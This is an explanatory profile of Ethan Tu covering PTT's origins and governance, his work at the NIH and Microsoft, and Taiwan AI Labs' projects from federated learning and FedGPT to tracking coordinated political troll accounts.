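# Ethan Tu's career: PTT, Microsoft and Taiwan AI Labs

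## How did PTT begin, and what was Tu's part in it?

Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾, also romanised Yi-Chin Tu) is a Taiwanese software engineer who started PTT, the largest bulletin board system in Taiwan, as a student in 1995. Tu later worked in the United States, at the National Institutes of Health and then at Microsoft. In 2017 Tu returned to Taiwan and founded Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei that Tu describes as non-profit. *講者介紹*, a speaker biography from Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, calls Tu "most well-known as the founder of PTT".

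### Bulletin boards on the university network

A bulletin board system, or BBS, is a text-based online forum where users log in, pick a board devoted to one theme, and read or post messages. In the early 1990s, users typically connected by dialling the host computer with a modem. Later systems used Telnet, an early internet protocol for operating a distant computer through a text window. PTT still works this way. In a talk transcribed on archive.tw, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes people writing there in text only, through Telnet or SSH (a more secure protocol for the same purpose), still using the coloured characters of the dial-up years.

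According to Taiwan Review's *The Local Networks* (2016), the Ministry of Education began an initiative in the mid-1980s to set up academic networks at universities, and hundreds of campus platforms followed over the next decade. They were meant to give students access to educational resources, but students soon used them mostly to talk to each other.

PTT grew out of code that programmers copied from one bulletin board system to the next. In October 1992 Nien-Hsing Chen, a professor at National Sun Yat-sen University, opened Formosa BBS, one of the first Telnet boards that could handle Chinese, using code from the open-source program Pirate BBS. Other programmers built Eagle BBS from that work, then Phoenix BBS, then Maple BBS. PTT's code branched from version 2.36 of Maple BBS, which ran a board called Sun of Beach.

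### September 1995

Tu described the founding in a 2022 radio interview, published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center as *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】專訪杜奕瑾(台灣人工智慧實驗室創辦人)*. Tu had run a dial-up board in high school, on a telephone line in the family basement. At National Taiwan University (NTU), several of Tu's classmates were administrators of the official university board, 椰林風情. Some users had been arranging one-night stands there under nicknames, and the university sent a letter asking the administrators to remove the nickname function. The students concluded that an official board would always be subject to somebody's idea of propriety. Several of them set up their own boards, and Tu, then a second-year computer science student, set up PTT. Accounts of the launch date range from 9 to 14 September 1995.

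The administrators found the machines without the university's help, which gave them a good deal of freedom, but they still depended on its network and had to follow its rules. The main site runs on Linux.

Sources differ on how far PTT was Tu's own creation. Taiwan Review names Tu alone as its creator. *Homegrown computer scientist powers Taiwan’s AI development*, published by the government outlet Taiwan Today, calls him a "co-founder", and Tang calls him "one of the people behind" the site. Tu says he "founded" PTT but insists that everyone contributed to its growth. These descriptions are easy enough to reconcile, since Tu opened this particular board and was its first administrator, while the motive, the code and much of the early labour came from a circle of students all doing much the same thing.

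The name has two explanations. One is that it came from Tu's user ID, which is still "PTT" on the site. Schoolmates called Tu "Panda" because late nights of video games left dark rings under Tu's eyes. "Panda Tu" gave the letters P and T, and Tu is said to have added the second T because it sounded better. The other explanation is that the letters stand for "Professional Technology Temple", a phrase that appeared for a long time on the early login screen. The Taipei Times gave it as the full name in 2011, and Tu has posted an image showing it. Most likely the ID came first and the students then found words to fit it, though nobody seems to have documented the order.

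Tu also founded a BBS club at NTU with the operators of several other campus boards, including Sun of Beach. The club promoted open-source board software and set up twbbs.org, a shared domain for Taiwanese boards. Tu left after graduating in 2000 and handed PTT to younger students, so much of what users now consider typical of the site was added later. The system by which readers push an article up (推) or boo it down (噓) dates from May 2002. The web version, which let people share PTT threads on Facebook, came in the early 2010s.

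### How the site is run

PTT is legally and socially a student club. The Electronic BBS Research Society, a student association at NTU, runs it. Tang stresses that PTT has never had shareholders or advertising, that it operates entirely within the academic network, and that anyone can read its source code.

Tu describes a system in which authority starts with the users of each board, who elect its moderators and can recall them. Moderators of related boards form a group, whose leader is supposed to know the field. For example, a law student leads the law boards and a horticulture student leads the horticulture boards. Site administrators rank above the group leaders and have separate duties, so the one who handles boards has no control over accounts, and vice versa. Administrators set general rules but are not meant to interfere in how group leaders and moderators run the boards. Every reader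 sees the same posts because no algorithm personalizes their ranking.

Moderators can have considerable power. On 30 July 2026, the moderator of Gossiping, the board for news and rumour, banned links to SET News and Mirror Media over reporting that the moderator considered inaccurate. Aotter Lab's *Data Deep Dive* (2026), a marketing company's analysis of web traffic, estimated that SET News would likely lose about 3.08 million clicks a month, or 17.5% of its traffic. Even with elections, control at the top remains with a narrow group. Tang has said, with approval, that the site in a sense serves only the whims of the NTU computer science students who maintain it.

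The academic connection also has legal consequences. A plaintiff sued because PTT had not given police the details of certain users. PTT argued that it is a unit of the academic network and, under Ministry of Education rules, hands over such data only on a warrant or similar order. The Taipei District Court dismissed the claim in October 2025, holding that PTT is not a telecommunications business and so is not subject to the disclosure duty the plaintiff invoked (臺灣臺北地方法院, *民事判決 113年度訴字第7241號*, 2025).

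PTT stayed non-commercial, but Bahamut, another Taiwanese campus board, became a business. Sega Chen (陳建弘), a postgraduate at National Central University, started it in 1996 as a student forum about video games. He turned it into a website in 1999 and in 2000 established a company, Oneup Network Corp., to run it. According to Taiwan Review, PTT and Bahamut were the two largest domestic discussion platforms in 2016, each with more than a million active registered users, so a campus board could also last as a business. Bahamut still passed up many chances to make money, according to *熱情是唯一的信念*, a university profile of Chen by 邱.

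### The Sunflower protests and the Taipei election

PTT's political weight became obvious in March 2014, during the Sunflower Movement, when protesters, many of them students, occupied Taiwan's legislature to stop a services trade pact with China. On the night of 23 March, some of them tried to storm the Executive Yuan, the seat of the cabinet, and PTT's Gossiping board passed 100,000 simultaneous users for the first time. New Bloom (2017), a Taiwanese magazine of politics and culture, reports that 177,734 people were online across PTT that night, about 60% of them following the protest. That is roughly 107,000 people, which is consistent with the Gossiping figure.

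Protesters also used PTT to organise. Users had opened a board for the trade pact by the morning after the occupation began, much of the crowdfunding took place through PTT, and people at the encampment shared important threads as QR codes. The year before, anger on PTT over the death of an army conscript, Hung Chung-chiu, had contributed to demonstrations of more than 250,000 people. The 2014 protest ended with the trade pact set aside until Taiwan had a mechanism for supervising such negotiations.

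In the Taipei mayoral election that November, Ko Wen-je, a surgeon running as an independent, beat Sean Lien, the son of a former vice president. Lien had opened a PTT account to win users over and met with scathing comments, which newspapers and television then repeated. In September PTT had broadcast live interviews with the three main contenders on YouTube, with users proposing the questions. Taiwan Review partly credits Ko's victory to his popularity with forum users, but it offers no voting data, and the same young voters might have preferred him anyway. There is better evidence that PTT reached people who never logged in, through news reports about what its users were saying.

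Tu had no hand in running the site through any of this, having left fourteen years earlier.

### How many people use it

PTT is usually said to have 1.5 million registered users, a figure that dates back to at least 2007. *PTT「戰神葛落魄」 靠筆戰磨練自己* (林, 2007) reported it in a student newspaper at National Chiao Tung University on 9 December that year. Six weeks earlier, *PTT鄉民現象* (蔡, 2007) had reported 1.2 million in the same newspaper, with more than 120,000 online at once. The site can hardly have gained 300,000 members in six weeks, so at least one of the two numbers was inaccurate. An NPR report carried by the American public radio station KETR (2024) still gave 1.5 million accounts.

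In 2022, Tu estimated that PTT had three to four million accounts and more than ten million readers, most of whom never log in through Telnet. The often quoted figure of ten million daily users is less plausible. Aotter Lab, using estimates from the traffic firm SimilarWeb, found that PTT averaged 41 million visits a month from Taiwan in 2026, or about 1.4 million a day. That count excludes Telnet and third-party apps, but they would have to account for most of the ten million for the claim to be true.

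Whether PTT is in decline depends on the measure. udn科技玩家's *維修沒人關心…PTT沒落了？* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese fan page lamenting that a maintenance shutdown, once front-page news, now passes almost unnoticed. It links the change to the rise of Meta's Threads and Dcard, another Taiwanese forum that began with students. Aotter Lab's figures show that the remaining users are loyal, with the average visitor returning 8.4 times a month and opening 9.4 pages a visit.

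### Bought accounts and false rumours

PTT's openness made it useful to protesters but also worth manipulating. Tu told a Taiwan FactCheck Center (台灣事實查核中心) programme that students at first leaked small, true stories on PTT's Gossiping board, and the press followed. Then public relations firms began planting stories there so that friendly media could report the "leak". Firms advertised "PTT word-of-mouth marketing" on shopping sites, and the programme's host recalled single accounts selling for tens of thousands of Taiwan dollars. Taiwan AI Labs has since published analyses of accounts that coordinate their posts.

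The worst episode came in September 2018, when Typhoon Jebi stranded travellers at Kansai airport in Japan. A rumour spread that China had sent buses for its citizens, that Taiwanese could board if they called themselves Chinese, and that Taiwan's own diplomats had done nothing. After the resulting criticism, a Taiwanese official killed himself. Foreign Policy's *Taiwan’s War on Fake News Is Hitting the Wrong Targets* reports that his widow disputed the accepted explanation and spoke of a fear of humiliation by superiors. PTT's share of the blame is also contested. A Taiwanese deputy minister traced a PTT post about the affair to a content farm in Shanghai, but that December a court in Nantou County pointed to a student in Taiwan. Hioe (2018) reports that the bus story seems to have begun in Chinese media and that Taiwan's newspapers and television then presented it as fact. Hioe also reports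 the defence that PTT users were among the first to expose it.

That year the administrators stopped accepting new users. KETR calls the pause brief and ties it to the typhoon post; Hioe mentions suspicions of government pressure. The Taiwanese technology article *PTT 解封重新開放一般 Email 註冊,須 AOTP 手機驗證* says instead that the administrators thought registration was too lax, and that the closure lasted more than two years. When they reopened general registration, new users had to verify a mobile number by text message, with one account per number. The closure curbed ghost accounts, but it also kept out younger people while Dcard was recruiting them, and some users complained that PTT's users were getting older.

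Moderators still deal with individual false posts. They can lock an article, check it and then decide whether it stays. Tang adds that PTT was among the first to sign a voluntary code against disinformation and that it refuses paid influence campaigns during elections. These measures do little about harassment, which New Bloom mentions alongside the site's misogyny and its users' habit of tracking down the identities of people who had angered them.

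Tu favors looser rules than many critics want. Feng (2023) reported for NPR that Tu opposes both heavier moderation and real-name registration because he believes they would let a system operator control public opinion. Tu accepts light checks that an account belongs to a human.

### Tu's later ties to PTT

Since 2000, Tu has spoken about PTT far more often than he has intervened in it. In 2015, while at Microsoft, he released a video for the site's 20th anniversary. He praised PTT for remaining a non-profit run jointly by its users, and said it had grown from a place for discussion into a tool for mobilising tens of thousands of people.

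In April 2018, Taiwan AI Labs and BiiLabs, a Taiwanese blockchain start-up, announced PTT.ai, the one attempt to rebuild PTT. TechNode's *ptt fighting for data justice* (2018) explains that PTT's management was fairly democratic, but its data still sat on a central server. The partners proposed to move the platform onto a distributed ledger, a record that many computers hold jointly, using a design called Tangle. Users would keep their own identity data instead of entrusting it to the site, and a "new PTT Coin" would replace the play money that PTT had always had. BlockTempo, relaying the BiiLabs press release, reported that writers could charge coins for a post or sell subscriptions, readers would buy coins to read, and the system would deduct a little from each interaction for upkeep. Migration was to be gradual, after stress tests.

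The migration was an odd fit for a site founded on the promise of equal, free and non-commercial speech, and Tu's laboratory and its partner announced it, not the students who administer PTT. There is no sign that it took place. The administrators later reopened registration with their own phone checks, and at the time of the 2025 court case PTT still held its users' registration data and was defending itself as part of the academic network.

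## What did Tu study, and what work did Tu do in the United States?

Tu earned his bachelor's degree at National Taiwan University in 1998. He had just finished a master's degree there in computer science and information engineering when he handed PTT to younger students in 2000. By 2003 he was working in the United States for the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He moved to Microsoft in 2006 and stayed until 2017.

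That chronology comes from a single speaker biography, and other sources confirm only parts of it. Chunghwa Telecom (2023), the Taiwanese telephone company on whose board Tu sits, included a short biography in its annual report to the US securities regulator. It lists the master's degree, without a year, and the move to Microsoft in 2006, but omits the NIH. The company repeated the wording a year later. It calls PTT a "non-profit open-source organization of the BBS club", an odd phrase that appears almost word for word in the speaker biography. Both texts therefore probably draw on a CV that Tu supplied, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

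The degree dates fit what Tu has said about PTT's founding. A student who started the second year in September 1995 would have entered the university in 1994 and finished a four-year degree in 1998, which leaves two years for the master's.

### The years 2000 to 2003

None of the biographies lists a post for Tu between the master's degree and the genome institute. The only possible clue is Tang's remark crediting Tu with "contributing to Yam's technical infrastructure". Yam was an early Taiwanese web portal. Tang gave no date or job title, and mentioned Yam in the same sentence as PTT while describing the early days of Taiwan's internet. Tu could easily have done this work as a student, so the remark does not establish that Tu held a job in that period.

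### The genome institute

The National Human Genome Research Institute led the NIH's part in the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. The project finished in 2003, the year Tu arrived. Researchers then had a reference sequence to compare their own samples with, but it was about three billion letters long, so they needed software to make the comparison.

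Tu's title there was "senior program leader", which in English could mean the head of a research programme. PTS gives the Chinese title as 程式組長, in which 程式 means a computer program, so Tu led a programming team.

The institute had a central unit for this kind of work, the Bioinformatics and Scientific Programming Core. In 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute described it as a service that helped the institute's own scientists with computational analysis. Its staff wrote tools as "generalized solutions" and then tailored them to individual investigators. For example, several laboratories might need to search long stretches of DNA for different patterns, with different tolerances for near misses, and one adjustable program would serve them all. Someone leading programmers in such a unit would have to learn what biologists needed, decide which requests justified a general tool,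 and check that the results made biological sense.

Tu may have worked in that unit, but no source places him there, and he could have led programmers elsewhere in the institute. If he was in the core, he did not head it, since Tyra Wolfsberg, one of the institute's scientists, was its associate director in 2004.

PTS also says that Tu worked on "cancer detection systems" and human genetic research at the NIH, but gives no details. None of the biographies names a paper or software from these years. Since Tu was at a genome institute, the systems were most likely programs for analysing genetic data from tumours or patients, not a test that doctors were already using.

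### Bing and Cortana

Biographers connect Tu with two Microsoft products, Bing and Cortana, which both came out after he joined the company. Microsoft's search engine still had the Windows Live name in 2006 and became Bing in 2009. Cortana, a voice assistant similar to Apple's Siri, came out in 2014. Users could ask it, by voice or text, to set a reminder, check a calendar or look something up through Bing.

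At the time, Microsoft was expanding its search engineering in both Asia and the United States. According to Microsoft, Hsiao-Wuen Hon, a speech technology specialist, founded its search development unit for the Asia-Pacific region and managed it from 2005 to 2007. The search business then grew quickly. Yahoo agreed in July 2009 to let Bing supply its search results, and the switch took until 2012, according to the entry on Bing by EPFL, the Swiss technical university. In 2011 Microsoft introduced Tiger, a new system for serving Bing's index, the stored record of which pages contain which words. It is unclear what part, if any, Tu had in these projects.

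Tu's usual title, principal development manager, is for an engineer who manages other engineers. "Principal" is a senior grade at Microsoft, well below the executives. A development manager assigns work, reviews designs and is responsible for shipping the software and keeping it running. In a similar job, a principal engineering manager in Suzhou, China, leads 45 engineers and scientists who work on Bing's spelling correction, document retrieval, and the freshness and credibility of its results, according to a Microsoft profile. No source gives the size of Tu's team.

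### Search and speech in many languages

A search engine has to interpret a query before it can look anything up. Microsoft's *Jingwen Lu*, a profile of another Bing manager, describes three parts of that work: correcting spelling, adding synonyms, and classifying what the user is after. All three depend on the language. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software must first decide where each word ends. Russian nouns change their endings, so a search for one form should also find the others. Spelling mistakes also vary by language. An English speaker may hit the wrong key, while someone typing Chinese by sound may pick the wrong character from a list of characters that sound alike.

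Engineers can reuse much of a program for each new language, but they need examples of real queries in that language and people who can judge the results. Both are harder to find for smaller languages.

A voice assistant must also turn sound into text, work out the request, pick out details such as a date or a name, carry the request out, and reply in natural speech. A mistake in turning sound into text usually spoils the later steps. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Cortana*, Cortana's speech recognition came from a project that Microsoft Research began in 2009 using deep neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Retraining such a network for another language requires recordings of many speakers and accents.

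La Razón's *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026) reports that Tu told Spanish-speaking journalists in Taipei he had spent 11 years at Microsoft in charge of AI research and development in more than 44 languages, including French, Russian and Spanish. The 11 years match the dates in the biographies, but Tu is the only source for the number of languages. They cannot all have been Cortana's, because Microsoft released the assistant in only about eight languages and Russian was not one of them. The number is more plausible for Bing, or for language software that several products shared. "In charge" could mean that Tu directed all of Microsoft's work in those languages, but for a development manager it more likely means he ran a team whose software the company used in all of them.

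### The conflicting job titles

None of the descriptions of Tu's rank comes from Microsoft, and none cites a patent, a paper or a specific feature of Bing or Cortana that Tu built. Readers have to judge them by how well they agree with each other and with what is known about the company.

"Principal development manager" is the best-supported title, used by both Chunghwa Telecom and a National Taiwan Normal University page about Taiwan's response to COVID-19. It is also the least flattering, which makes it easier to believe. Chunghwa Telecom places the post in the "Microsoft AI and Research Group", but that group dates only from September 2016. 7wData's *Why Cortana’s new boss is obsessed with artificial intelligence*, a repost of an interview with the Microsoft executive Harry Shum, explains that the company formed it by combining the Bing and Cortana teams with Microsoft Research. The full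 title can therefore describe only Tu's last months at the company, though he may have done much the same job before the reorganisation.

Sources give different titles for Tu's role in the Asia-Pacific region. Chunghwa Telecom says Tu "had also been the Chief R&D Officer" and led the development of AI services there. The German Marshall Fund's *How AI Is Shaping Taiwan’s Security, Society, and Strategy*, the notes to a podcast with Tu, gives the title as "Director of AI Research and Development in Asia-Pacific". PTS uses the Chinese title 研究總監, or research director. These are probably the same post, since 總監 is usually translated as "director" but could just as easily be translated as "chief officer". Tu may have held the post before or while working as principal development manager, and Chunghwa Telecom's wording allows for either.

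Tu's job was not the top research job in the region. Boao Forum for Asia's *Hsiao-Wuen HON* (2019) lists Hon as chairman of Microsoft's whole Asia-Pacific R&D group two years after Tu left, and a director of AI services would presumably have ranked below whoever held that position. The English text from PTS lists Tu as regional AI director "for 11 years", which is almost certainly wrong, because he would have had to start in 2006, ten years before the AI group existed. Most likely someone attached the length of Tu's whole stay at Microsoft to his most impressive title.

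It is also odd that an Asia-Pacific director was responsible for French, Russian and Spanish. Perhaps the title referred to where the engineers worked, not the countries they served. The Suzhou team, for instance, works on problems that affect Bing's results in general. Tu himself was apparently based in the United States at the end, since PTS reports that he returned to Taiwan from there in 2017.

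The claim that Tu ran Cortana comes from Tang, who has worded it differently each time. Tang called Tu "director of Cortana Technology" in one talk and "director of Cortana and speech technology" in another, and on a third occasion said "I think, director of Cortana, Microsoft speech AI". Tang seems to have been recalling the title from memory. Other people have better claims to the product as a whole. Chatbot Summit's *Ed Doran*, another speaker biography, credits Doran with co-founding Cortana and leading its product planning. Shum oversaw both Cortana and Bing as head of the AI group, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Heung-Yeung (Harry) Shum FREng*, and had been in charge of developing Bing from 2007 to 2013.

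More modest accounts of Tu's role in Cortana are credible. PTS calls him "a key figure" in its development, and the German Marshall Fund says he helped shape it. Both descriptions would fit a manager whose engineers built an important part of Cortana. Chunghwa Telecom does not mention Cortana.

TaiwanPlus' *When AI Sings* imprecisely describes Tu as "once a Microsoft researcher". Microsoft Research was separate from the Bing and Cortana teams for most of Tu's time at the company, and the job the sources most agree on was in engineering management. The confusion may come from the word "Research" in the merged group's name.

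## Why did Tu return in 2017, and what has Taiwan AI Labs done?

Tu gave his reasons for returning in 工業技術與資訊 (2019), the monthly magazine of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute. In 2015, while he was still at Microsoft, he thought AI resembled the early internet and was about to change industries everywhere. Taiwan had been early to the internet, and Tu recalls that Tencent, Baidu and Google came to learn from the Taiwanese portal Yam. Taiwan still produced excellent programmers, but most of them made their careers elsewhere. He cited Aja Huang (黃士傑), an engineer behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Feng-hsiung Hsu (許峰雄), the central figure in IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Tu wanted to bring different ideas and "air" to Taiwan, and to do AI research there as a non-profit.

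This recollection dates from 2019, when Tu had an interest in promoting his laboratory, but it fits his argument at the launch that Taiwan's long experience with hardware and growing skill in software could give it a central place in AI. Tang is "sure that he took a huge pay cut", which sounds like a plausible guess. The magazine reports that Tu recruited engineers at high salaries.

### The launch

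Taiwan's Ministry of Science and Technology discussed the plan publicly on 27 April 2017. According to Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017), the lab was to open in Taipei later that year and bring together AI expertise from universities, government and companies. Tu was already looking for specialists in cloud services, mobile apps, and speech and image recognition. The science minister, Chen Liang-gee, said the lab would complement the state's investments, which included NT$5 billion (US$167 million) for AI servers and training. That money was part of a government infrastructure programme, and Chen did not promise any of it to the lab. Tang, then a minister without portfolio, hoped the lab would help universities, non-governmental organisations and small firms adopt AI through data exchange and open-source projects.

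Taiwan News' *AI is key to shackles of business* (2018) dates the lab to April 2017, which was the month it was announced, and reports that Tu had received more than 1,000 applications by October 2018. The speaker biography for Tu's talk *The Advantages of Taiwan* (2019), at the Technical University of Dortmund, gives the founding year as 2016. This is wrong because the lab was still only a plan in spring 2017. Perhaps Tu began preparing it in 2016 and the biography uses that date.

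### Money, legal form and staff

The 2017 announcement described the lab as "privately funded" by Taiwanese companies and investors, including the chip designer MediaTek, but gave no amounts. Andrew Ng, the American AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, visited later and wrote in *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs* that the lab runs on "government and private financing". The two accounts are compatible if private backers funded the start and public money came later, perhaps through joint projects with ministries and cities.

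One small public payment is on record. In December 2025, Taiwan's Foreign Ministry paid the Taiwan AI Development Foundation (台灣人工智慧發展基金會) NT$80,499, about US$2,500, towards one person's trip to Cyber Week, a security conference in Tel Aviv. In its grant report, *一一四年度補助案成果報告書*, the foundation describes its long-term work as using AI to strengthen democracy, countering cognitive warfare and promoting federated learning, a description that also fits the lab's work.

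The foundation is therefore probably the lab's legal entity, or closely related to it. Tang says that Tu runs "a foundation called AILabs" and is "basically running a charity", and elsewhere calls the lab a non-profit. These descriptions agree, though none comes from an official register. A Taiwanese foundation has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits to owners, but it can charge for work, pay engineers well and work with for-profit companies.

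Taiwan AI Labs lists the companies YaTing Intelligence and TAIMedimg as "strategic partners" on its About page. TAIMedimg works with the lab on federated learning, while YaTing Intelligence develops FedGPT, an AI system for businesses. YaTing has its own chairman, Cheen Liao, but it very likely grew out of the lab, because it shares its name with the lab's speech transcriber and the lab still had a "Yating Music Team" in 2024. The term "strategic partner" does not show who owns either company or whether money flows back to the foundation. It is reasonable to call the lab a non-profit, but that description does not cover everything sold using its technology.

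Ng wrote that the lab, like OpenAI, "started as a nonprofit", which leaves open whether it remained one. According to Ng, Tu said the lab takes on socially important projects that are hard to fund commercially and publishes all its work. Professors on sabbatical there told Ng that they had more engineering support than a university could usually offer.

The staff has numbered around a hundred for years. *Taiwan AI Labs Founder Ethan Tu*, the National Taiwan Normal University page, mentions about a hundred engineers in 2020. An undated business listing, village.do's *Taiwan AILabs*, gives 126 employees, but most of its text comes from the 2017 announcement, so the number may be unreliable.

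### How federated learning works

Hospitals hold the scans and records that medical AI needs, but they can rarely pool them. Deleting names often doesn't make a record anonymous. *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) notes that a computer can reconstruct a patient's face from a CT or MRI scan of the head. Federated learning keeps the data at each hospital and sends the model there to be trained.

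Usually, a central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains the model on its own patient records, which changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The hospitals send the changed parameters back but keep the records. The server averages the parameters it receives into a new shared model and sends that model to the hospitals for another round of training. Hospitals can also exchange models directly with each other, without a server.

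Formally, the hospitals look for the parameters φ that minimise

L(X; φ) = w₁L₁(X₁; φ) + w₂L₂(X₂; φ) + … + w_K L_K(X_K; φ)

Here L₁ is the model's error on the first hospital's private data X₁, w₁ is the weight given to that hospital, and K is the number of hospitals. A common choice is to weight each hospital by its share of the patients.

Suppose three hospitals train a model together, and one of its parameters currently stands at 2.00.

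| Hospital | Patients | Weight | Change after local training | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| B | 600 | 0.3 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| C | 400 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Together | 2,000 | 1.0 | | +0.19 |

The server raises the parameter to 2.19 and sends it out again. A plain average of the three changes, with C counting as much as A, would have been +0.10. A real model has millions of parameters and goes through many rounds. The example also shows a drawback of weighting by size, since the parameter rose even though C's patients pulled it down. If C treats an unusual population, the shared model may suit it poorly.

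No hospital sees another's records, and each can withdraw. The protection is incomplete because the updates come from patient data and can carry traces of it. Rieke and colleagues note that a model can memorise information under certain conditions, and that somebody with access to the model might extract it. One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single patient's record can affect the result much. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Training on encrypted data is another option.

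The method also has practical drawbacks. When the model gets a patient wrong, developers cannot open that patient's record to see why. Hospitals must agree on data formats, and the longer each trains alone between exchanges, the weaker the guarantee that the joint procedure finds the best shared model. Even so, Rieke and colleagues report that federated models have matched models trained on pooled data and beaten those trained at a single hospital. Several of these researchers worked for NVIDIA or Owkin, which have a commercial interest in the method.

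Tu sometimes uses the term "federated learning" much more loosely. He applied it to a contractual arrangement when he told TaiwanPlus that people who donated their voices to the lab's AI singers would share in future revenue. Federated learning in the technical sense would require the recordings to stay with the donors, but the lab has its own recording room where visitors can contribute.

### Transcripts, hospitals and bridges

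The lab's first popular product was Yating (雅婷逐字稿), an app that turns speech, such as a meeting, into text. According to Tu, it became the most downloaded app on Google Play in its first week, presumably in the Taiwanese store, passing Gmail and other popular apps. That ranking shows that people were curious about the app, but it is weaker evidence that they kept using it. The lab then noticed that people with hearing loss were interested in Yating and added a subtitle mode.

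By early 2019 the lab also had a number of medical partners:

- Taipei Veterans General Hospital, for software that reads brain tumour scans
- National Taiwan University Hospital, for screening and labelling medical images
- the emergency department at Taipei Medical University, for automatic sepsis warnings
- Taiwan's disease control agency, for recognising malaria

The lab photographed Tainan's Anping district from the air with 360-degree cameras to help the city inspect bridges and buildings. Ng saw a project that estimated traffic flow from video. Tu listed all of this as proof that the lab could solve real problems, but he gave no error rates or patient counts, so it is hard to tell which of these systems got beyond a trial.

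### The pandemic

The lab had been building tools for genome sequencing, drug screening and medical images since it opened, and in February 2020 it began applying them to COVID-19. Its staff compared virus genomes and used them with investigators' findings to work out how infections had spread. They were also developing software to detect the disease on chest X-rays and ways to trace contacts and monitor people in quarantine through Bluetooth signals.

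An algorithm screened more than two thousand existing medicines for a treatment and identified remdesivir, an antiviral that its maker had earlier tested against Ebola. The university page overstates the evidence by calling remdesivir "the first potential cure" and saying clinical trials had proved it effective. In the American ACTT-1 trial of 2020, hospital patients recovered in a median of 10 days on remdesivir and 15 on placebo, but the difference in deaths was too small to rule out chance. In the World Health Organization's much larger Solidarity trial, which ended in 2022, 14.5% of patients died on remdesivir and 15.6% died without it, which was also not a clear difference. Patients already on ventilators did not benefit, while those receiving oxygen without ventilation benefited slightly. The drug worked best when given early. In a trial of high-risk patients outside hospital, a three-day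 course cut hospital admissions from 5.3% to 0.7%.

The screening identified remdesivir, which helps some COVID-19 patients but cures few. It was already a known candidate, since American doctors had given it to a COVID-19 patient in January 2020 and Chinese hospitals were testing it by February.

Islander, another project from that period, monitored more than 20 news websites to identify influential voices and trace false stories to their source. Tu gave the example of Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, who had accused people in Taiwan of racist attacks on him. Tu searched comments by Taiwanese citizens and found no clear evidence of such attacks, though this could not rule out abuse in places the search did not cover.

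### FedGPT and the AI singers

The lab launched FedGPT on 26 January 2024. Its About page describes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with more than 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Traditional Chinese, presumably the amount of text used in training. The lab markets FedGPT as a model that a company or ministry can run on its own premises, so that trade secrets and customer data stay there. This resembles the privacy argument for federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together, but running a model in-house does not by itself mean that it was trained that way.

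Taiwan AI Labs says that hospitals, financial firms and public bodies use FedGPT, but it doesn't name any. The lab's own use is better documented. In a press release about a training programme with Tamkang University, it reports that its departments use FedGPT to work together. The programme, announced in November 2025, teaches people to build AI agents without writing code. Tu has also looked for customers abroad. According to an older version of the lab's About page, it proposed an "alliance-grade FedGPT" at an AI exhibition in the United States in 2024. The lab has also partnered with DS Federal, an American health technology company, to reach the US public health and national security markets.

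For its music project, the lab worked in 2024 with the singer Li Jianfu on a Mandarin singing platform that well-known performers had trained and authorised. In 2025 it introduced two AI singers, one male and one female, developed with artists in Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. Twenty-two groups of human singers wrote songs for the project, and the lab chose two of the groups to make an album with the AI voices. Tu says he wants to help every music company in Taiwan make its own AI music. The revenue promised to voice donors depends on the model becoming commercial.

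### Tracking coordinated accounts

The lab also studies social media accounts that push political messages together, using Infodemic, a platform it developed between 2020 and 2023. It sorts them into "troll groups", which Central News Agency's *'Troll' accounts taking cues from China state-affiliated media* (2023) defines as clusters of accounts whose activity is suspiciously synchronised. The definition concerns behaviour, so a group can qualify even if everything it posts is true. In its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), the lab numbered groups and followed them on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and PTT.

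The lab then compared the groups' themes with those of Chinese state media such as the People's Daily and Xinhua. In December 2023, it reported that the groups changed their narratives when those outlets did. Tu said the outlets had portrayed the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) as pushing Taiwan towards war from September to November (Taipei Times, 2023). In a talk after the election, he said troll accounts had increased before the vote and were spreading false information through short videos (Taipei Times, 2024).

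Similar themes may suggest a link, but Taiwan's opposition also criticises the DPP, and everyone reacts to the same news. Timing can help separate these explanations. In *Fabricating the Facts*, a Leiden study based on 16 interviews, Schneider (2026) quotes one analyst who finds it unnatural when influencers repeat a Chinese state media story within two minutes. Another said the criticism usually starts with the opposition Kuomintang, and fake accounts then amplify it.

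The lab's latest study, published with the German Institute Taipei, Germany's representative office, concerns the local elections of 28 November 2026. It examined "Blue Sky 1010" (藍色天空1010), an anonymous source of unproven allegations against politicians. According to SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026), the lab identified 641 coordinated accounts that posted little, commented heavily and moved from one topic to another. About 90% of the Blue Sky revelations appeared in the last 72 hours before the vote, when their targets had little time to answer. Some accounts encouraged readers to put questions to Meta's AI chatbot, so that the allegation could spread without the accounts writing it where moderators could find it. The lab judged the operation highly local.

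That conclusion makes the study more credible in one respect, because the lab often warns about China but did not blame it here. It also fits what the scholar 杜聖聰 told Newtalk (2026) the day before the election, when he warned against inferring from a wave of China-linked deepfakes that foreigners were behind Blue Sky. By his account, the affair began on Dcard in early November and spread to PTT, Threads and X, so it had been building for weeks before it peaked in the final 72 hours. Even so, coordination alone does not show who was behind the activity, because committed supporters who agree on a target in a group chat may look much like paid commenters.

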